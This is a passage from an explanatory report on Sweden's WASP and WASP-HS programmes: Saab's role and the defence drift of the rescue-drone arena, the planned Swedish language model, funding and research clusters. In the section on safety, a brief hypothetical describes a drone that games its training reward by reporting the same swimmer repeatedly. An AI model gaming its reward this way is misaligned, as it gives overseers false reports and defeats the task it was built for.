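Saab has the largest visible role. Saab's *WASP: shaping the future of Swedish industry* describes how the arena uses the company's SAFE command system and autonomous Piraya boats. Jesper Tordenlid, the arena's long-time project leader, and Christian Grante, whom WASP now lists as project leader, both come from the Saab group. Two of the four core-team companies listed in WASP's *WARA Public Safety*, Saab Kockums and Combitech, belong to Saab. The arena's rules allow at most two partners from the same group.

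The Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), which buys equipment for the armed forces, has a smaller role. It is not in the arena's core team, but WASP mentions it among the agencies the arena has attracted, along with air traffic control, the maritime administration and the rescue services.

The arena's stated purpose has moved closer to defence. Around 2019, Combitech's *Research arena for collaborative autonomous rescue systems* described the objective as a research platform for rescue at sea. WASP's *Demo week 2025* (2025) lists talks on trust in Swedish defence innovation in the programme for that year's demonstration week. WASP's *WARA PS demonstration week 2026* (2026) describes the next year's event as being about strengthening "total defence", the Swedish term for combined military and civil defence. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably explains much of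 the change.

Military interest was there earlier, though. At the arena's 2019 demonstration, a Saab representative presented OCEAN2020, which Army Recognition's *OCEAN2020's Baltic Sea Live Demonstration lead by Saab* (2021) describes as an EU-funded defence research project. In 2021, Saab led a naval exercise for the project with 13 unmanned vehicles. Saab (2021) listed a Piraya among them, the same type of boat that rescued swimmers at Gränsö. This shows how easily the equipment serves both rescue and military purposes, though it does not prove that the exercise used software from WASP.

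Gunnar Holmberg, who coordinated Saab's part in WASP, expected the division between military and civilian systems to matter less. Technically, this is hard to dispute, since a drone that can find and follow a person in the water can do the same with a soldier. Petter Bedoire, Saab's chief technology officer, openly defends the connection. He argues that research within Sweden strengthens national security and keeps Saab at the forefront of defence technology.

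A critic could object to the influence of a defence company that leads the arena and helps choose the scenarios researchers work on. A critic could also object that a doctoral student who joins to work on sea rescue has little say over what a defence company later does with the results, and that "public safety" is too mild a name for some of the uses. These last two objections are weaker, because Sweden needs both rescue services and a defence, and WASP mentions defence in its own invitations, so students have some warning.

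### Swedish language models

WASP's arena for media and language trained the programme's first large language model, GPT-SW3, with Nvidia, the research institute RISE and the national centre AI Sweden. WASP calls it the first large language model for the Nordic languages. The work continues with Ericsson, mainly on models for particular uses.

A more ambitious attempt began on 20 February 2026, when the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026) announced WARA AI-TRICS (AI Training and Inference Compute at Scale). Its first project is a large Swedish language model for public agencies, media companies and other organisations. The model is meant to cover Swedish institutions, from government decisions to the school system, as well as the language. Researchers from eight universities will build it, and authors, book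 publishers and news companies will contribute edited text for training. The partners have promised to respect copyright. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson took part in the presentation, but the announced funding came from the foundation.

WASP is paying up to SEK 30 million for the model, and its total funding may reach SEK 40 million, about $4 million. That is the price of two NEST projects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, at least 25 times as much. The real gap is smaller, because WASP's figure excludes two large costs, the publishers' text and the computing time on Berzelius, KAW's supercomputer at Linköping. Even so, the project is unlikely to match the leading American or Chinese models in general ability.

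The better reasons for the project are more modest. Swedish agencies could run a model whose training data they know, publishers could settle the terms on which developers use their books and articles, and Swedish researchers would learn how to train a large model from start to finish. But commercial models already write good Swedish, so agencies will probably adopt the new one only if they care more about control over data and copyright than about performance.

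### The publication record

WASP counts 2,242 publications between 2016 and 2023, of which 48 per cent have international co-authors and 25 per cent have co-authors in industry. Linköping University Library compiled the figures from the databases Scopus and Web of Science. The figures cover conference papers, journal articles, book chapters and doctoral theses by WASP's students, postdocs and recruited faculty while they were active in the programme.

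The industrial share is high partly because many of WASP's doctoral students are company employees (29 per cent at the end of 2021), so their papers have an author in industry. The international share is also hard to judge without the same figure for Swedish AI researchers outside WASP. Neither percentage measures how good the papers are. WASP reports at least 20 best-paper and similar awards a year, which is a better sign of quality, though a programme of this size should win some.

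Michael Felsberg's computer vision laboratory at Linköping published more than ten papers at leading conferences in 2024, and Felsberg says that WASP sped up its research by an order of magnitude. The group was already strong in 2015, so it would have made some of this progress without WASP.

### What WASP means by safety

WASP's descriptions of its research often mention safety, usually in the engineering sense that a system should work as intended and not hurt anyone. Olov Andersson's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Learning to make safe real-time decisions under uncertainty for autonomous robots*, is a typical example. Industrial students at Zenseact have developed methods that the company is building into the simulations it uses to test driving software. The software researchers' work on verification (checking that a system meets its specification) also concerns safety in this sense.

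Security is a separate matter because it concerns deliberate attacks on a system. It has the clearest budget of any part of WASP's safety work, with five cybersecurity NESTs and SEK 200 million from KAW.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The drones at Gränsö can illustrate how this differs from reliability and security. A drone that loses a swimmer in fog is unreliable, and one that an intruder can steer is insecure. A drone would be misaligned if its developers rewarded it in training for every person it reported, and it learned to report the same swimmer repeatedly. It would do this even in good weather with no intruder, because the reward encouraged it. Verification would not catch this if the specification contained the same mistake. Researchers on catastrophic risk worry that such errors in much more capable systems could lead to a loss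 of human control.

WASP's ten-year report names no project on alignment or catastrophic risk. Such work may still exist, because the report presents selected examples from a programme with hundreds of doctoral students. But WASP wrote the report to show the programme's impact, so it would probably have included a major effort on alignment.

The 2026 NEST call listed "Resilient, Safe AI Systems" as one of ten suggested topics. It did not define the phrase, so teams working on alignment or sensor failures could both have applied under it. Teams could also propose other topics, so the list does not show what the seven winners will study.

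Some of WASP's other research could help with alignment, though that isn't its purpose. The best candidate is the mathematicians' attempts to explain how neural networks work, because people who understood a model's inner workings would have a better chance of noticing that it had learned the wrong goal. Explainability alone is weaker evidence of an interest in alignment. WASP's *NEST project Brain Inspired AI Design of Topological Magnets for Sustainable Computing* describes a materials project that is meant to be explainable at every stage, but the aim is to help scientists understand magnetic interactions.

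WASP's emphasis suits its partners, who mostly make vehicles, robots and networks and have to show that these work. The Swedish language model may change that emphasis. Mazur wants the model to be "safe" and "ethical", and the foundation says that the publishers' texts reflect Swedish values and norms. Well-edited training data can influence how a model writes, but its output may still include invented facts or help with a harmful request. Before a public agency can rely on the Swedish model, the AI-TRICS researchers will have to train and test its behaviour. That work will be much closer to alignment research than WASP's work on vehicles and robots.

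## WASP-HS and its research on AI, ethics and society

WASP-HS, where HS now stands for "Humanity and Society", is a programme hosted by Umeå University. It funds social scientists, lawyers and humanities scholars to study questions such as what the law allows when a public agency uses a language model to help decide who gets a benefit, and how the agency's staff will behave once they have the tool. An agency needs to know both before it starts using the model.

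### Why the foundations started a second programme

Peter Wallenberg Jr. chairs both KAW and the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. In an account published by the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation, he recalls that KAW's decision to put SEK 3 billion into WASP led to discussions about people and society, which concluded that these subjects needed research too. They lay outside KAW's main fields, so two sister foundations took on the new programme. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation mostly supports the social sciences, and the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation mostly supports the humanities.

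In March 2019, WASP (2019) announced that the first of the two foundations intended to spend at least SEK 300 million. By the formal launch later that year, both foundations were taking part and the budget had risen to as much as SEK 660 million over ten years, according to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI*.

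The plan also depended on Virginia Dignum, who studies the ethics of AI and had come to Umeå as one of the first professors WASP recruited with its AI money. Wallenberg called Dignum's availability a crucial factor, and it was a main reason for placing WASP-HS in Umeå. Dignum became the scientific director. Kerstin Sahlin, an organisational researcher at Uppsala who used to head humanities and social sciences at the Swedish Research Council, has chaired the programme from the start. By March 2025, Christofer Edling, a sociologist at Lund, had taken over as director, with Helena Lindgren of Umeå as co-director, according to Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program*.

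Dignum wanted the programme to develop ways of designing AI that does not clash with human values. One problem Dignum had in mind was bias, because a system that learns from existing records also learns the prejudices in them. Dignum mentioned one known case of results prejudiced against women and another of results prejudiced against people of colour.

WASP-HS has its own chair, director, host university and research money, so its researchers do not answer to WASP's management. The programme is less independent of WASP's donor, because Wallenberg chairs a main funder of each programme and Umeå University lists KAW as a third funder of WASP-HS. Its researchers therefore still depend on the foundations behind WASP, a technical programme that they may want to criticise.

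### Targets and budget

At the launch, the foundations planned for up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research groups and twelve visiting professors. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS*, a profile of the programme, mentions some 100 doctoral students among roughly 250 researchers and students, well above the original 70. It does not explain how many of the 100 receive their salaries from WASP-HS. WASP's graduate school also admits students with outside funding, and if WASP-HS does the same, the comparison overstates how far the programme has exceeded its plan.

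The profile does not give the number of research groups or visiting professors, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether WASP-HS has reached the other two targets. It also omits how many students have graduated and where they work, which WASP publishes for its own students.

The foundations have added SEK 105 million and three years to the grant, which now stands at SEK 765 million for 2019–2031. The average has fallen from SEK 66 million a year under the first plan to about SEK 59 million. WASP has grown much faster, so the WASP-HS budget, which equalled 22 per cent of KAW's commitment to WASP at the launch, now equals 12 per cent.

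Part of that difference is because WASP runs for longer. Per year, WASP-HS gets about a fifth of what KAW gives WASP. It also has about a fifth as many doctoral students, so the annual gap reflects the programme's smaller size rather than the cost of WASP's robots and computers.

### The first 28 projects

The first 16 projects began with a grant round in 2019. They received SEK 6 million each over five years, a total of SEK 96 million, according to WASP-HS's *16 projekt inom AI och autonoma system får anslag*. In December 2020, another 12 projects received a total of SEK 69.8 million, according to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems*. Uppsala got six of the 28 projects, twice as many as the host university.

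The humanities foundation funded only two of the 28 projects, at SEK 4.9 million each, and together they received 6 per cent of the money in these rounds. Humanities research probably had a larger share than this, because some of the other projects are hard to classify. Amanda Lagerkvist's project at Uppsala, for example, is about the existential and ethical questions raised by AI that recognises people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits.

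Several projects deal with machines that people meet in person. Ericka Johnson at Linköping studied how trust, empathy and accountability work when robots care for people. Lindgren, now the co-director, worked on digital companions that could help people manage stress. Barry Brown at Stockholm University studied the social world of self-driving vehicles. His research complements WASP's work on path planning for these vehicles, because a car following a safe path can still confuse a pedestrian who expects a nod or a wave from the driver.

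An early project at Umeå University comes closest to work on alignment. Its researchers wanted to know how far AI can behave in line with ethical principles and social values. According to the university, they planned to find out what people expect of AI, then use the findings to develop methods for designing and evaluating AI systems. They would test the systems in a simulated community where artificial agents interact with each other and with the AI.

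The researchers would then compare the simulated behaviour with three real cases: pluralism in political debate, critical scrutiny of public decisions, and people's self-determination when a virtual coach advises them on health. Simulated people behave as programmers assume real people do, and the comparison would check those assumptions. If the simulated citizens questioned automated decisions more often than real ones, for example, the simulation would make such decisions look safer than they are.

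The project also shows what social research can add to technical work on alignment. An engineer can try to make a health coach pursue a chosen goal, but a patient may care more about deciding freely than about losing weight. Engineers need to know about such conflicts before they can write a sensible specification.

Jonas Tallberg's project at Stockholm University, which received SEK 6 million over three years, studies the international rules now emerging for AI. According to Stockholm University's *Research project The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg's group asks what the main features of these rules are, why they have taken that form, and whether they can handle AI's effects on society in a just and democratic way. The group combines legal and political analysis with normative analysis, meaning argument about what the rules ought to be. It needs both because knowing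 which governments or companies pushed for a rule does not show whether the rule is fair.

The five-year grants for the 2019 projects should have ended by now, so a summary of the projects' findings would be useful. The foundation's profile of WASP-HS makes a case for the importance of the programme's questions and names six example projects, but it does not report what any of them found. It therefore gives little evidence that the programme has succeeded in answering those questions.

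### Five research clusters

In May 2025, WASP-HS began awarding larger grants and chose five research clusters, each a team from several universities working on one theme for five years. They share SEK 142.3 million, according to Uppsala University's *Anna Foka leads new research cluster on AI and cultural heritage*. The average of about SEK 28 million per cluster is more than the SEK 20 million that a WASP team can get from a general NEST call, but each cluster's money is split among several universities. The cluster on the welfare state has SEK 25.7 million for researchers at seven universities, or less than SEK 4 million per university if divided equally.

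| Cluster | Led from | Leader | Earlier WASP-HS project, 2019 or 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures of Culture and Memory | Uppsala | Anna Foka | AI and cultural heritage collections |
| AI, Structural Change, and the Future of Work | Uppsala | Oskar Nordström Skans | Effects on jobs when firms adopt AI |
| AI, Power, and Politics | Umeå | Simon Lindgren | Artificial agents in online political debate |
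| The AI Welfare State | Södertörn | Anne Kaun, with Stefan Larsson and Malin Rönnblom | Larsson: AI transparency and consumer trust |
| The Rule of AI | Örebro | Martin Ebers (contact person) | None as project leader |

Four of the five clusters have a leader who already held a grant from the first two rounds. These researchers know the field and each other, and a long programme can build on what they learned. But newcomers may find it harder to introduce questions that were not part of the programme in 2019.

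In the cluster on work, the economist Nordström Skans plans to study what happens to employees when AI takes over some of their tasks, and when their employer uses it for recruitment and personnel matters. The group will also study inequality, unemployment, job satisfaction and how men and women, or other groups, end up in different occupations. It also aims to work out how society should organise retraining, according to Uppsala University's *Funding for research clusters in AI to understand AI’s societal impact*.

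A study of this kind must account for differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not. If the adopters were already growing, their employees might do well even if AI had no effect. A good comparison would follow similar workers in similar firms, starting before any of the firms adopted AI.

The welfare cluster examines the risks of using AI in public services, including false information, biased decisions, breaches of privacy, welfare fraud and dependence on foreign infrastructure. According to Lönnqvist (2025), in *The AI Welfare State*, the researchers will mainly study national agencies and may use interviews, observation and mapping of existing systems. Larsson wants to know who governs the introduction of AI, by what means, and which legal rules should apply.

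Karlstad University's *Research cluster The AI Welfare State* divides the work into imaginaries (the shared pictures people have of what AI will do), governance and practices. Imaginaries can matter as much as the software. For example, an agency that expects AI to remove human error may cut the staff who would have caught the AI's mistakes.

WASP's planned Swedish language model would be a natural case for this cluster to study, because the cluster is concerned about dependence on foreign systems. The researchers could track whether agencies adopt the model and what officials do when they disagree with its output.

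Simon Lindgren's cluster studies AI and political power in three areas, according to Umeå University's *AI, Power and Politics* (2025). The first is public debate, including disinformation and how online platforms govern what people see. The second is whether decisions made with AI remain legitimate, open and accountable. The third is the balance of power between states and companies in AI development. Political scientist Eva Erman leads the cluster's work at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

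The culture cluster studies how AI changes cultural heritage, collective memory and authorship. Foka wants the people concerned to take part in the research, and connects it to both cultural representation and the environmental impact of AI. Covering both in five years could be difficult, because a study of how AI describes museum objects needs different methods from a study of AI's energy use.

The Rule of AI divides its research into two halves. One examines how EU law, Swedish law and private standards regulate AI, and how developers interpret these rules. The other examines regulation that uses AI, according to Örebro University's *WASP-HS Cluster "The Rule of AI"*. An authority might use AI to search for breaches of the law, while a company uses it to check its own compliance. If both rely on similar software, they could overlook the same breach, so the second half is directly relevant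 to whether the rules studied in the first half work.

The clusters and the first 28 projects account for SEK 308 million, or 40 per cent of the programme's budget. WASP-HS also pays for recruitment packages, its graduate school, international exchange and projects from later rounds.

### Cooperation with WASP

When WASP announced its sister programme in 2019, its board chair, Mille Millnert, expected the new programme to benefit WASP's graduate school. He hoped the school's students would better understand how their technical projects relate to the social sciences and humanities. WASP requires all its doctoral students to take a short ethics course, and in 2025 the two programmes held a joint summer school on resilience and regulation.

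On 1 April 2026, seven years after WASP-HS was first announced, WASP opened the two programmes' first joint call for projects (WASP, 2026). The call offered SEK 8 million for two to four projects lasting one or two years. Each application needed one lead researcher from each programme, and WASP planned to announce the winners in September.

WASP was to pay up to SEK 6 million of this and WASP-HS up to SEK 2 million. Under the rules in WASP (2026), WASP's share could fund only postdocs in existing WASP groups, up to SEK 3 million per project. The WASP-HS share could fund the salaries of WASP-HS researchers, up to SEK 1 million per project. A team could use the money to place a social scientist in a technical group, or a WASP researcher in a social science group to develop new AI methods there. The second kind of project may produce good research but would do little to bring social questions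 into WASP.

WASP-HS probably cannot steer WASP on these terms. WASP contributes less than a thousandth of its total budget to the call, which lets social scientists join technical research but gives them no say in which technical research WASP funds.

Edling and Sahlin describe a different purpose. Edling says engineers may think they have solved a problem, but then something else happens when people start using the solution. Sahlin stresses that people's skills and ways of working must keep up with the technology, and wants more dialogue with companies, the public sector and the general public. By this account, WASP-HS is useful if it helps those who buy, use and regulate AI, even if WASP's engineers never change a project because of it. Its independence is then an advantage, because researchers who needed WASP's approval would find it harder to report that a system had failed.

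This answer works well for the welfare state, where agencies can decide whether to buy a system and how to use it, but less well for choices that engineers make early. One example is WARA Public Safety, the test site for drones and rescue boats. By the time an agency buys a drone that can follow a person, the developers have already decided what it records and when an operator can overrule it.

The joint call allowed teams to place social scientists in WASP's research arenas, and this arena would be an obvious choice. WASP could go further at little cost by asking WASP-HS researchers to help judge the relevance to society of applications for its large team grants.

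### Influence on policy and work on advanced AI

WASP-HS has good access to policymakers. When the programme launched, Dignum was one of 52 experts the EU had appointed to advise on its AI strategy. But the appointment came before the programme had funded any research, so it is better evidence of why the foundations wanted Dignum than of the programme's influence. The welfare cluster's partners include government agencies, so officials can hear about problems early and researchers can gain access to the agencies.

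WASP-HS research also addresses the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI. In *Flexibly unpredictable?*, Larsson (2025) examines how the Act tries to regulate a technology that keeps changing, and draws partly on work in the welfare cluster. At a workshop held by The Rule of AI in Örebro on 1 June 2026, one speaker asked who governs fundamental rights under the Act, according to the workshop programme (WASP-HS, 2026).

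This shows that WASP-HS researchers work on current policy and talk to some of the people who make it. Showing that they changed a policy would require tracing a particular rule or agency decision back to their research. Government inquiries, agency guidelines and consultation replies often cite the research behind a proposal, so they would be good places to look.

Advanced AI has a small place in the programme's plans. Neither the titles of the first 28 projects nor the universities' summaries of the five clusters mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control. Some of the research is still relevant, because Tallberg's questions about international rules and Lindgren's about the balance of power between states and companies would matter more if AI became much more capable.

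At the Örebro workshop, Samuel David Carey gave a talk on how private power creates "systemic risk". The AI Act uses that term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, but the term has other meanings in law and finance, so the talk's title alone is weak evidence of work on catastrophic risk.

The programme's focus is reasonable, because social scientists usually study things that have already happened. Sahlin says that WASP-HS already goes beyond this by studying a change while it is under way. Interviews with officials can show how an agency uses AI today, but they reveal little about systems that do not yet exist. Even so, legal scholars and political scientists can work out in advance who should have the authority to stop a dangerous system, and governments would need the answer before such a system appeared.

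### WISSH

On 19 November 2026, the Wallenberg foundations announced a much larger programme for the same disciplines, the Wallenberg Initiative for Social Sciences and Humanities (WISSH). It will run until 2039 and have 275 doctoral students, 100 postdocs, about 50 career-track positions and some visiting professors. KAW is funding it with the two foundations that started WASP-HS.

WISSH's budget is probably SEK 2.5 billion. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *The Wallenberg Foundations award SEK 2.5 billion to a research program* (2026) has that figure in the headline but 2.4 billion in the text. The Swedish version, Knut och Alice Wallenbergs Stiftelse's *Wallenbergstiftelserna anslår 2,5 miljarder kronor till forskningsprogram inom samhällsvetenskap och humaniora*, has 2.5 billion in both places, so the lower figure looks like a mistake in the English text. Either way, WISSH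 will have more than three times the budget of WASP-HS.

The foundations cite the rapid rise of AI as a main reason why technology and natural science are not enough. Peter Wallenberg Jr. says that the humanities and social sciences have been underfunded for many years. The foundations' own funding favoured technology in 2019, when they gave WASP-HS about a fifth of what KAW had committed to WASP.

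The announcement does not mention WASP-HS, and the foundations have not called WISSH its successor. WISSH appears to be an addition, at least for now, because WASP-HS has funding until 2031 and the foundations say their existing grant programmes will continue alongside WISSH. After 2031, WISSH could take over some of the same research. But it covers all of the humanities and social sciences, and the announcement reserves no money for AI, so researchers who study AI would have to compete with historians, economists and others in these fields.
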